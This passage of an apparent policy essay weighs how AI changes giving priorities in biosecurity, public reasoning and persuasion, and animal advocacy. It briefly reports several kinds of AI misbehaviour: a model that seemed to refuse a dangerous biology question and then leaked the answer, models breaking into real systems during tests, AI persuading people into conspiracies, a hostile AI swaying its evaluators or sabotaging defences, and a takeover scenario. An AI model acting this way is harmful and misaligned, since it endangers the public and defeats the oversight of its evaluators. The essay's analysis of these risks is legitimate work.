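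Someone who judges global health work by its effect on the AI transition may be right that this effect matters more than the lives saved, but they would have little reason to choose bednets, or to work in the poorest countries at all. A health fund that chose its programs this way would give up lives it knows how to save in return for an effect it has no way to measure.

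## Biosecurity and resilience to catastrophe

Biosecurity, the work of preventing dangerous outbreaks and limiting their damage, can affect the AI transition much more directly than bednets can. Somebody using AI to cause a pandemic is one way the transition could go badly, and a good stock of masks would reduce the harm. Bednets would affect the transition only after people had grown up, earned more or come to trust their government.

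AI can give an attacker knowledge, but the attacker still needs materials and a population that the disease can spread through. So if knowledge becomes easier to get, defences that work however much the attacker knows become more valuable. The main ones are:

- screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what customers ask for and who they are
- disease surveillance that can spot an outbreak early, even of a germ nobody has seen before
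- masks and other protective equipment
- clean indoor air, through ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light
- vaccine platforms, which are production methods that manufacturers can quickly adapt to a new disease

Supporters say that biosecurity work now prevents more deaths than before, because AI makes attacks more likely. Some also say that a hostile AI, or a person using one, would find it harder to threaten a society that can withstand pandemics. Others say that people and institutions prepared for pandemics could help in any AI emergency. These three claims rest on quite different evidence.

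### More people who could do harm

Suppose 1,000 people want to start an outbreak, 1% of them know how, and half of those could get the materials. That leaves five dangerous people. If screening cuts the share who could get the materials from half to a tenth, only one is left, so screening stops four. Now suppose AI raises the share who know how to 3%. There would be fifteen dangerous people without screening and three with it, so the same screening stops twelve. It stops three times as many people for the same money, although the world is less safe than before.

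Biosecurity has always aimed to prevent pandemic deaths, so preventing them is a direct benefit even when someone uses AI to cause the pandemic. But a pandemic caused with AI is also part of how the AI transition goes. A donor can include the prevented deaths in the accounting formula either as a direct benefit or as an effect on the AI transition, but including them as both would count them twice.

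How much AI raises the value of biosecurity work depends on how much it helps attackers. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* argues that the danger will be much greater if automated research produces weapons faster than people can build defenses. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. They gave nine reasons why biological attacks are rare, and Olvera came away thinking that AI may change this less in the near term than people fear.

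### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best public test of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the production of a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each result came from.

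The main outcome was finishing the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) did so. This is no sign that AI helped, but with only nine successes the estimate is imprecise. The true success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, but the tasks were far harder than they expected. If AI had really raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase.

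Other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62).

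Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group thought less of the models' help by the end than in the second week. On one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model, so more practised users might have got more help from the same models.

The trial also used models that are now more than a year old. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only in August, for the last part of the study. The organisers supplied a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build, but a real attacker could also have more skill, or a team. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

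Models have improved since. *Building a three day early warning*, from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models and watches for outbreaks, reports that the leading models now outscore every human expert SecureBio has tested, in the expert's own field. Developers report strong results on similar tests. But the models in the trial had been chosen for their high biology scores, and nearly all the novices who used them failed, so even higher scores don't show that novices using newer models would succeed. Finding out would require another trial with 2026 models.

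In April 2026, SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes appeared to refuse a dangerous question and then revealed the answer by solving a closely related one. Even a company that wants its models to refuse may not notice when these safeguards fail, which is a good reason to have defences outside the model.

For the three central tasks, the trial's combined analysis estimated the effect of AI at 1.32 times, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If AI increased the number of capable attackers by that much, screening in the earlier example would stop about five people instead of four, or about nine at the top of the range. The trial therefore supports giving somewhat more to biosecurity, but any much larger shift would have to be based on what newer models can do. Natural pandemics would still justify much of the work even if AI added nothing to the risk.

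### Withstanding a hostile AI

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* includes an ending in which an AI releases an engineered disease and sends drones after the survivors. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that technologies already under development make such a "clean victory" much less realistic. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light could slow the spread of a disease even before anyone noticed it. Automatic testing could tell people within hours that they were infected, and other sensors could detect unknown viruses.

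A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* objected that AI would also be producing the defences in this scenario. If the best AI systems were working together against us, they could fail to deliver a crucial defence, or deliver a poor one.

This is a strong objection to relying on a vaccine that AI would have to design during an attack, but a much weaker one to relying on a filter installed five years earlier. So if the point of biosecurity is to survive a hostile AI, donors should prefer simple equipment that people can install and check before the AI is powerful.

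The reader also expected a superintelligent AI to find a better method than any we can think of. Suppose it has five independent ways to defeat humanity, each with a 50% chance of working, and can try them all. The chance that at least one works is 97%. If one of the five is disease and we block it completely, the chance falls only to 94%. But if the attacker had only two such methods, blocking disease would cut its chance from 75% to 50%. Resilience to pandemics therefore helps most against a weaker opponent, such as a small group that uses AI to make one terrible threat. A government with good masks and clean air has less reason to give in to that group.

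Some ways of preventing an attack could make the AI transition worse. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that AI makes it harder for governments to stop people developing biological weapons, unless AI has totalitarian power over society, in which case humans have already lost control. Giving an AI system the power to watch everybody might prevent an outbreak, but unlike installing air filters, it might also make a takeover easier.

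Better defences could also make AI companies less careful, or give them something to cite when critics ask them to slow down. If early warning cut the deaths from an attack by a fifth, the companies' added carelessness would have to make attacks 25% more likely to cancel the benefit. One defence seems unlikely to have that large an effect, since companies also worry about lawsuits, regulation and their reputations. The second concern is harder to dismiss, because a grant that costs a company little could help it avoid a rule that would have reduced the risk more than the grant did.

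### Pandemic skills in another emergency

SecureBio is the best example of biosecurity expertise moving into AI. People who understand dangerous biology now test models before companies release them, and their findings can directly affect a release. The case for the pandemic charity began with a 1 in 100 chance that its officials would be in a position to influence the AI transition. These evaluators are already in such a position, although companies still have to act on their findings.

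Another case is a project at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. The project will look for legal and practical barriers that stop AI developers and biosecurity experts from sharing information across borders, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used*. If it finds ways around them, others could use the same arrangements for AI risks unrelated to biology.

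The adviser's story about health officials has much less support. Even within biology, skills may not carry over well. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes a scientist who complains that American policy confuses preparing for natural pandemics with defending against deliberate attacks. Mauroni is sceptical of the alarm about AI and biology in general, but the complaint is a problem for the adviser's story whether or not that scepticism is justified. If training for influenza leaves officials unready for a biological attack, it will presumably help them even less with an emergency that involves no disease.

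Some recent AI incidents were of that kind. SecureBio notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed within about a month that their models had broken into other companies' real systems during cybersecurity tests. A health ministry could have helped very little. It might have known how to act on incomplete information, how to brief ministers and whom to call abroad, but so would many other departments. COVID-19 also showed that a country can prepare on paper and still respond badly.

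### What "AI resilience" money buys

Funders have started to pay for biosecurity explicitly because of AI. The largest new funder is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of the company OpenAI. In March 2026, Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* announced that the foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, as a start on a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. The $1 billion also covers jobs and community programmes.

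In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba compares AI resilience to the building codes and fire brigades that made fire safer to live with. When he wrote, the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Its four parts are biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people, so a donor can't tell from the total how much will go towards stopping a pandemic.

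The Foundation's $17.2 million grant to SecureBio is easier to assess. SecureBio sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs without choosing in advance which germs to look for, and the grant is meant to cut the time between collecting a sample and having a usable result from fourteen days to three. If infections double every four days, a warning eleven days sooner would arrive when there are about a seventh as many infections. The money covers a year's work, so the improvement could arrive in time even on short AI timelines. SecureBio says a system that could protect a whole country would cost significantly more.

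The grant also creates a conflict of interest, because another team at SecureBio evaluates OpenAI's models. The two teams have separate leaders and budgets, and the grant places no limits on what anyone there may publish. The evaluators published criticisms of GPT-5.5 while the application was pending. This makes open pressure less of a worry, but an evaluator could still become slightly more lenient over the years without being asked.

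Other support comes as access to AI instead of money. In October 2026 the British government put £100 million into an AI biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic are adding up to £200 million (Stan 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). The companies' share consists of credits and access to their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* similarly offers a biology model to vetted developers and US government partners. Such offers suit vaccine research and sample analysis, but credits can't buy a stockpile of masks. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the intelligence age* lists "trusted access" to models for defenders as the first of its five priorities.

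Older funding sources are smaller. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the AI Safety Fund has given more than $5 million to 11 projects, only some of which concern biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's grant came out of $1 million that OpenAI divided among 14 organisations.

### Which projects rise and which fall

Lewis's test for suspicious convergence is whether a new reason changes what people fund. Here that depends on which of the three reasons a funder has in mind. The table gives a rough judgement of how each kind of project's priority changes, relative to other biosecurity work, once natural pandemics are no longer the only concern.

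| Project | More attackers with AI | A hostile AI | An AI emergency without disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Up | Little change | Down |
| Early warning of unknown germs | Up | Up | Little change |
| Masks and clean indoor air | Up | Up most | Down |
| Vaccine platforms | Up | Down if they need AI | Down |
| Exercises for officials | Little change | Down | Up if they go beyond disease |
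| Preparation for one known disease | Down | Down | Down |

The kind of attacker also matters within each column. Screening may stop a beginner who has to order DNA from a company, but it won't stop a state with its own laboratories. A RAND report from August therefore proposes nine strategies for a range of possible attackers (summarised in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

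The OpenAI Foundation's plans roughly fit the first column. Zaremba reasons that AI could help people create many different threats, so the Foundation will favour defences that work against any germ, including early detection, protective equipment and cleaner air. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* has a similar list of respirators, sequencing, ultraviolet light and DNA screening. Coefficient Giving began work on biosecurity five years before COVID-19 and already focused on technological risks, so it is not suspicious that its list still looks sensible now that AI is a concern.

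Yet Coefficient Giving's *Request for proposals biosecurity* puts sequencing-based detection, ultraviolet light and adaptable medical countermeasures outside its current priorities, though it may still fund them. The two funders don't necessarily disagree. Coefficient Giving helped pay for SecureBio's earlier expansion, and it makes sense for one funder to fund other work when another is ready to pay for the next stage. So a project can become more important because of AI and still be a poor use of the next dollar.

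The pandemic charity would have to change more than either funder. Its advice on stockpiles should shift from drugs for particular diseases to equipment that works against anything airborne. Its exercises should include a deliberate attack, and perhaps an emergency that doesn't involve disease. The donor should also look again at the rival charity that stockpiles masks. In the first comparison, that charity had 150 units of direct benefit and none through AI, but if AI makes engineered pandemics more likely, the masks may do more for the AI transition than the pandemic charity's training does.

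## Public reasoning and shared knowledge

A better forecast has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas a mask protects its wearer whatever the government believes about AI. Forecasting is part of what effective altruists call epistemics, meaning how well individuals, experts and institutions form true beliefs and act on them. The field also includes journalism, fact-checking, citizens' debates and the AI tools that people now build for all of this work.

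According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), good advice could help officials and company leaders see problems coming and avoid serious errors during the AI transition, when AI may speed up research and leave them with many unfamiliar decisions to make in a short time. The essay proposes developing AI fact-checkers, forecasters and policy advisers sooner than companies otherwise would, and getting governments to use them. Its author guesses that society is more likely to rely on AI advice too little than too much, because governments adopt new technology slowly and officials may distrust it. He also expects many of the essay's ideas to turn out misguided or even harmful.

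### The decision that has to change

For any of this to affect the transition, somebody has to decide something differently.

| Practice | Who has to act on it | A decision it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Ministers and regulators | Whether to require tests before a dangerous ability appears |
| Investigative reporting | AI researchers, investors and voters | Which company to work for, fund or regulate |
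| Fact-checking | Voters and legislators | Whether to back a new rule after an AI accident |
| Citizens' deliberation | Legislators | Whether to adopt a citizens' proposal on AI |
| AI advisers | Officials and executives | Whether to release a model or hold it back |

Better information often leaves a decision unchanged. Suppose a regulator can delay an AI model's release for testing that would catch any danger, but the delay does 10 units of harm. Releasing a dangerous model untested does 100 units of harm, so delay is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above 10%. A regulator who estimates the chance at 5% and then gets a more accurate forecast of 8% will still allow the release. If the forecast were 15%, the regulator would delay the release instead, reducing expected harm by 5 units.

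Some of these decisions will also stop mattering. Forethought points out that AI researchers now have a lot of influence through their choice of employer, but will lose most of it once AI can do their research. A reporter who wants to influence that choice has to publish before then.

### Forecasts and citizens' assemblies

According to *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025), people forecast 23% more accurately when a language model helps them. That is a large gain, but the regulator in the example benefits only if it moves the estimate across the 10% line. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that decision-makers use AGI forecasts to prepare for a range of futures, and link each forecast to a choice they might face. This is sensible when forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to mid-century. A ministry could decide now what it will do if AI starts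 to automate AI research, without agreeing on the year.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. *From Prediction to Foresight* warns that a prediction may come true because people believed it. For instance, if a government believes a respected forecast that a rival country will have AGI in two years, it might start the crash programme that makes AGI arrive that soon.

A Forethought writer is pessimistic about attempts to improve voting and public deliberation. Researchers have recommended better methods for decades, but he knows of no major institution that has adopted them to a significant degree, and he thinks this is because new procedures shift power. Ireland is a partial exception. In 2017 an assembly of randomly chosen citizens recommended loosening the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban in a referendum the next year. The process took about a year and a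 half, which would be too slow if the shortest AI timelines are right. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an AI assistant that would check facts, summarise feedback and spot contradictions during citizens' discussions. That might produce better or quicker recommendations, but legislators would still have to take them up.

### Notes on misleading posts

The social network X has a fact-checking system called Community Notes, in which users write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts for which somebody had proposed a note and compared the 6,757 that received a public note with similar posts that didn't.

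They estimate that a note cut reposts by 46% after it appeared, but by only 12% over the post's whole life. This implies that about three quarters of the sharing had already happened when the note appeared. Evidence from other researchers is mixed. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites a team that first found a 61% drop in the spread of misleading posts, and later found no effect on engagement.

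AI might produce notes faster. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared the 1,614 notes it wrote with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On average, raters on the left, right and centre all preferred the AI's notes, but X showed 13% of them publicly, compared with 18% of the human notes. AI writers could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so their notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), from the builders of X's tools, reports that AI writers have made the system faster and increased the number of helpful notes, while people still decide which notes X displays.

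The AI's advantage was large on posts about health and conspiracy theories but small or absent on posts about AI-generated content, which is discouraging for a donor who cares about the AI transition. Li and Bakker suggest that the tool does best where authoritative sources already exist, and a new AI incident would have few of them.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

Experiments with AI conversations measure belief more directly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then spent about eight minutes discussing it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to change their minds, while others discussed an unrelated topic with it. The discussions about the conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two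 months. A September 2026 correction to the data lowered the number of believers in the main analysis from 2,190 to 2,044 but did not change those conclusions.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 2,193 people, that removed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out why this works. The effect survived when the researchers told people that the AI would try to persuade them, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. People might therefore persuade as well as AI if they had the same evidence to hand.

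In an AI emergency, the facts often wouldn't be known yet. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison. It reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. Little was known about either attacker, especially the man who shot Trump. Conversations with AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about the events by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with an unrelated chat. After the Trump shooting, the AI relied less on facts and more on urging caution while so much was unknown.

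The lasting effects were uneven. Two months after the Trump experiment, a second gunman was caught near Trump, and people who had talked to the AI about the first attack had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, a test planned in advance found no effect of the conversations on beliefs about a later attack on a church, though participants who had talked to the AI scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs. A habit of careful thinking that carried over from one crisis to the next would be very useful in the AI transition, but these results are only weak evidence that the conversations build one.

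### Persuaders can use the same tools

Conversations with AI can talk people into false beliefs as well as out of them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when told to argue for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when told to argue against it. The ordinary version, with safeguards, argued for the theory just as readily and was about as effective.

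The same experiments also had some encouraging results. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by less than 5. A later conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracies. But a dishonest campaigner can choose a model that doesn't refuse, and won't arrange for a correction afterwards.

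Skilled people can't easily outargue such a campaigner. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be a person or an AI, then rated the policy again. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

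| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, against an AI held to human speed and length | 0.0 |

The last row suggests that the AI won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners were almost no more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of what the partner wrote was false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people across three earlier experiments and found that the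 methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate. So anyone who wants to spread false beliefs can use the same advantage that makes AI good at correcting them.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The shift in policy opinions had also shrunk after five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for AI and from 7.3 to nearly nothing for human persuaders. The team hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, but it covers a much longer period than earlier ones.

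If the AI's effect halves every three or four months, as those figures roughly imply, a conversation two years before a vote on AI would shift opinion by about a tenth of a point. Nobody knows whether the decline is that steady or whether repeated conversations would prevent it. Still, one-off persuasion probably matters most in the weeks before a decision, which favours whoever can act quickly. A donor who wants to protect public reasoning might do better to fund a team that can answer false claims within a day than to fund a large campaign years in advance.

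Persuasion about AI could also target a very small audience. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI system with harmful aims could try to influence the people who check it. A misleading explanation could matter more if it convinced a dozen of these evaluators than if it convinced a million voters.

### When knowing more makes things worse

Accurate information might lead a government to race for advanced AI. Suppose a government can share the benefits equally with a rival, or spend 2 units on a race for all of them that it has a 60% chance of winning. If it believes AI is worth 10 units, racing has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 2, or 4, and sharing is worth 5, so it shares. Then its advisers correctly report that AI is worth 100 units. Racing now has an expected value of 58 and sharing is worth 50, so it races. If it then learns that a race has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe that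 leaves nothing for either side, the expected value of racing falls to 0.7 × 60 − 2, or 40, and it goes back to sharing.

All these reports were true, but giving the government only the first would have been worse than giving it none. The second report would change the government's mind only if the danger was above about 13%. So work that teaches officials how powerful AI will be could do harm if it leaves out how dangerous a race is or whether a rival would keep its promises.

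Forethought gives some reasons to expect well-informed governments to cooperate. An economy that doubled every six months would threaten those in power in both Washington and Beijing, so both governments might prefer to slow down. Each would probably find out if the other cheated, and a guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is better than an 80% chance of all of it. But Forethought also acknowledges that a country could gain a great deal by breaking an agreement before its rival noticed.

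The usual defence of epistemics is that accurate beliefs help under most views of what should be done. Two regulators may disagree about how much harm it does to delay an AI model, but each will choose better, by their own standards, if they know how likely the model is to be dangerous. A donor who is unsure which AI policy is right therefore has a reason to fund better information instead of a particular policy. This argument works well for a single decision-maker with decent aims, who can at worst ignore what they learn. It fails when those aims are bad, since an accurate forecast also helps a would-be dictator plan to seize power, when others react to what someone knows, as in a race, or when people learn only the part of the truth that tempts them.

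### Built for AI, or described that way

Some epistemic projects make sense only because of the AI transition. Forethought suggests an agency that rates AI models on whether they leave users with more accurate beliefs, and a fund that pays AI systems to research strategy once they are good enough at it. Rules that require models to use accurate arguments are another example, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that such rules can work.

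A project doesn't belong in this group just because it uses AI. An AI that writes notes about vaccines does a job that people already did without AI, and donors can judge it by whether fewer people believe false claims about vaccines. Its makers would need a further argument to claim that it improves decisions about AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that fact-checking organisations have limited influence today because people don't widely use or trust them, and describing their work as preparation for AI doesn't change that.

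Lewis's test helps with the cases in between. Suppose a forecasting website runs 500 questions a year, 20 of them about AI, and its founder starts to claim that it matters mainly for the AI transition. She could reasonably say that questions about elections and wars keep her forecasters in practice. But she should also be adding questions about AI, and she should be able to name an official who wants the forecasts and say what that official would do differently if a forecast were 15% rather than 5%. If she can't, the website may still be worth funding for its forecasts about elections and wars. Similarly, a newspaper that exposes corrupt judges may be worth funding because it benefits its readers, whether or not any of them ever has a say over AI.

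## Changing values before the transition

Better information helps people get what they want, but it doesn't determine whose suffering they care about. A government with perfect forecasts of the AI transition could still leave hens in cages. Some advocates therefore try to change people's values, and they think this is urgent because AI might make permanent whatever values people hold during the transition.

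The argument for changing values before the transition starts from lock-in, a state in which values, laws or distributions of power become very hard to change. AI could cause this by running companies and governments by rules that nobody can rewrite. Those rules would depend partly on what people believed and what the law required when lock-in happened. A campaign that won a new norm just before then could affect everyone who lived afterwards, while the same campaign a few years later might achieve nothing.

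Suppose a law that protects hens would normally last ten years. If there is a 1% chance that AI fixes it in place for 10,000 years, this lock-in adds an expected 100 years of protection, ten times the ordinary benefit. If the chance is 0.01%, it adds only one year. A permanent law can also do harm, because AI might otherwise have made egg farms obsolete, and a rule about how to run them could help keep them open. With a 0.6% chance of a helpful lock-in and a 0.4% chance of an equally harmful one, the expected gain falls from 100 years to 20.

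Animal advocates have debated this argument most explicitly. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* (June 2026) retells a story by Tse Yip Fai about an American campaigner in 1935 who hears that farmers are moving chickens into indoor cages. The campaigner decides this will never work, because hens without sunlight lack vitamin D and disease spreads in crowded barns. The campaigner keeps helping horses and dogs, but then companies start selling fortified feed and antibiotics, and factory farming takes over. The story is a good argument for acting early but a weaker one for establishing norms, because plenty of Americans in 1935 already objected to people whipping horses, and those objections did little for hens.

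### The debate of March 2026

EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) collects arguments from 23 to 29 March over the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". The practical question was whether animal advocates need their own projects or can rely on other people's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

Aidan Kankyoku, who leads Anima International's work on AI and animal welfare, argued that how the arrival of transformative AI goes will decide practically everything about animal welfare from then on. He therefore called animal welfare a "wholly-owned subsidiary" of the effort to make AI go well. He wanted most of the animal welfare movement's resources to go to projects that can explain how they would make AI better for animals. He thought AGI that was good for humans had a 70% chance of being good for animals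 too, but that even a 10% chance of failure would be too high to ignore.

Kankyoku also advised campaigners to treat AI systems as their main audience. These systems learn from text, so news coverage and online argument would leave a record that people knew factory farming was wrong and fought it. Future systems could learn from that record even if no human reader changed their mind. Kankyoku spent most of his first decade as an activist on attention-grabbing campaigns and had come to doubt that they worked. His new argument supports them again, which is a reason for some suspicion by Lewis's tests, although most of the movement would have to change what it does to follow his advice.

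Tremlett (2026), in *AGI & Animals*, invited voters to explain their votes, and many pointed out that technology has so far been good for people and terrible for farmed animals. Erich Grunewald agreed, but expected this to reverse. He thinks people's attitudes to animals have improved, but cheap factory farming has outweighed the improvement. Because meat substitutes have more room to get better and cheaper than meat does, he expects that acting on those attitudes will eventually cost little. Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the Wild Animal Initiative, gave animals only about a 30% chance of a good outcome, because an AI that served humans well would probably follow something close to today's human values. Jim Buhler voted 0% to indicate that nobody should base decisions on any answer, because he thinks too many considerations on both sides could each reverse the conclusion.

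Steven Rouk saw a slight majority on the "disagree" side in the final vote. Votes clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with a large gap around "mostly agree".

Some of this disagreement is probably about words. In *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)*, a live discussion held during the week, Lee Wall counted a lock-in of today's values as AGI going badly for humans as well. Someone who made the same predictions but called that outcome good for humans could have voted the opposite way.

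### Which norms could last

Before the debate, Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, the researchers who discounted the cage-free egg pledges, reviewed AI-focused animal projects for Anima International. They thought some ideas deserved a few months of research but found hardly any ready for funding. They advised against building a mass movement around AI and animals, and against moving money out of promising projects to shape the values of AI systems.

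They do take lock-in seriously, and their main suggestion for further research is to study how to prevent harmful kinds. But they expect technology to replace farmed animals, as tractors replaced oxen. Most animals in a transformed world would then be wild ones that people kept for sentimental reasons, and a permanent rule about hens would do little to help them.

Even a kind-sounding rule could do damage. West's example is the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which would give every being a right not to have its genes altered in ways that threaten its healthy functioning. He fears that if AI enforced this right forever, nobody could modify farmed animals to feel less pain.

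Wall also expected particular laws, such as state rules on cultivated meat, to gradually disappear after AGI. Wall found it easier to imagine AI making a broad intuition permanent, such as the belief that humans matter more because they are cleverer, or that people should leave nature alone. Many animal lovers hold the second belief, but it could be the most harmful one to make permanent if most wild animals suffer more than they flourish, as several participants in the debate assumed.

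So the norms most likely to last are much more general than the ones animal campaigns usually win. Kankyoku reaches a similar view in Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*. He is 98% confident that AI should treat animals as sentient, 85% confident that it should work to reduce suffering and increase happiness, and 70% confident that it should work to abolish slaughter for food, clothing and research. Current training methods can't convey these degrees of confidence, so an AI might treat a suggestion as a rigid rule. He therefore wants to find the smallest set of values that would protect animals. That set might contain only the principle that compassion and fairness extend to anything capable of suffering or autonomy. Advocates could promote this principle together with people who worry about digital minds, and might meet less opposition if they didn't emphasise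 animals.

Others would rather lock in as few values as possible. In the symposium, Tremlett preferred AI that people can keep correcting over AI with specific values, because today's values are probably wrong and people need time to improve them. But an AI that accepts any correction also obeys whoever controls it, and they may never care about animals.

### A price for animal-specific work

Dickens (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, asked whether an extra dollar does more good on general alignment or on making an aligned AI care about animals. The animal work is useful only if somebody solves general alignment (a 12% chance in the model) and an aligned AI wouldn't have been good for animals anyway (a 30% chance, according to Dickens). But he guesses that the animal problem is 3 to 30 times cheaper to solve, and that each dollar spent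 on it has the effect of one to ten dollars because early spending draws other people into a neglected field.

If both ranges have a lognormal shape, with a long tail of high values, their averages are about 12 and 4. Multiplying these by the two probabilities roughly reproduces the model's result:

12 × 4 × 0.12 × 0.30 ≈ 1.7

A dollar spent on the animal problem therefore makes about 1.7 times as much useful progress as a dollar spent on general alignment (90% interval: 0.22 to 5.1). If only benefits to animals count, the ratio rises to 2.7 (0.34 to 7.9), mainly because general alignment by itself helps animals only 70% of the time.

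Dickens calls this a close call. The advantage of animal-specific work depends on a guess about recruitment. If early spending attracts nobody else, the ratio falls from 2.7 to about 0.7, and general alignment becomes 1.5 times as good for animals as the animal work. The result is even more sensitive to how bad a bad future would be. Dickens assumes it would be only 1–10% as bad as a good future would be good. Somebody who expects people to spread wild-animal suffering across the universe could reasonably use a figure a thousand times higher, which would strongly favour the animal work.

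The model compares two kinds of AI work and leaves out ordinary animal campaigns, so it gives little support to Kankyoku's advice about the movement's resources. Dickens himself would put advocacy for a pause in AI development ahead of both kinds of AI work.

### From people to AI systems

A norm could last because people stay in charge and keep believing in it, or because AI systems adopt it. According to Anima International's June essay, AI's own values may make no difference if it remains a tool that anyone can customise. They matter more if a few companies' models advise people on important decisions, and most if AI makes the decisions itself. Vaintrob and West add that even then competition might determine how AI systems behave, just as farmers who care about animals today struggle to compete with those who use cages.

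Kankyoku's campaign advice relies on influencing models through their training data. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, so it picks up attitudes along with facts. This also works against animals, because people have written so much that takes eating them for granted. By June, Anima International was also warning that developers no longer train on everything they find online. They use AI to sift billions of documents and keep the ones that will improve their models. Anima International now recommends well-sourced Wikipedia articles about animal welfare over large volumes of text. A protest could still influence a model, but only if a developer chose to include an account of it in the training data.

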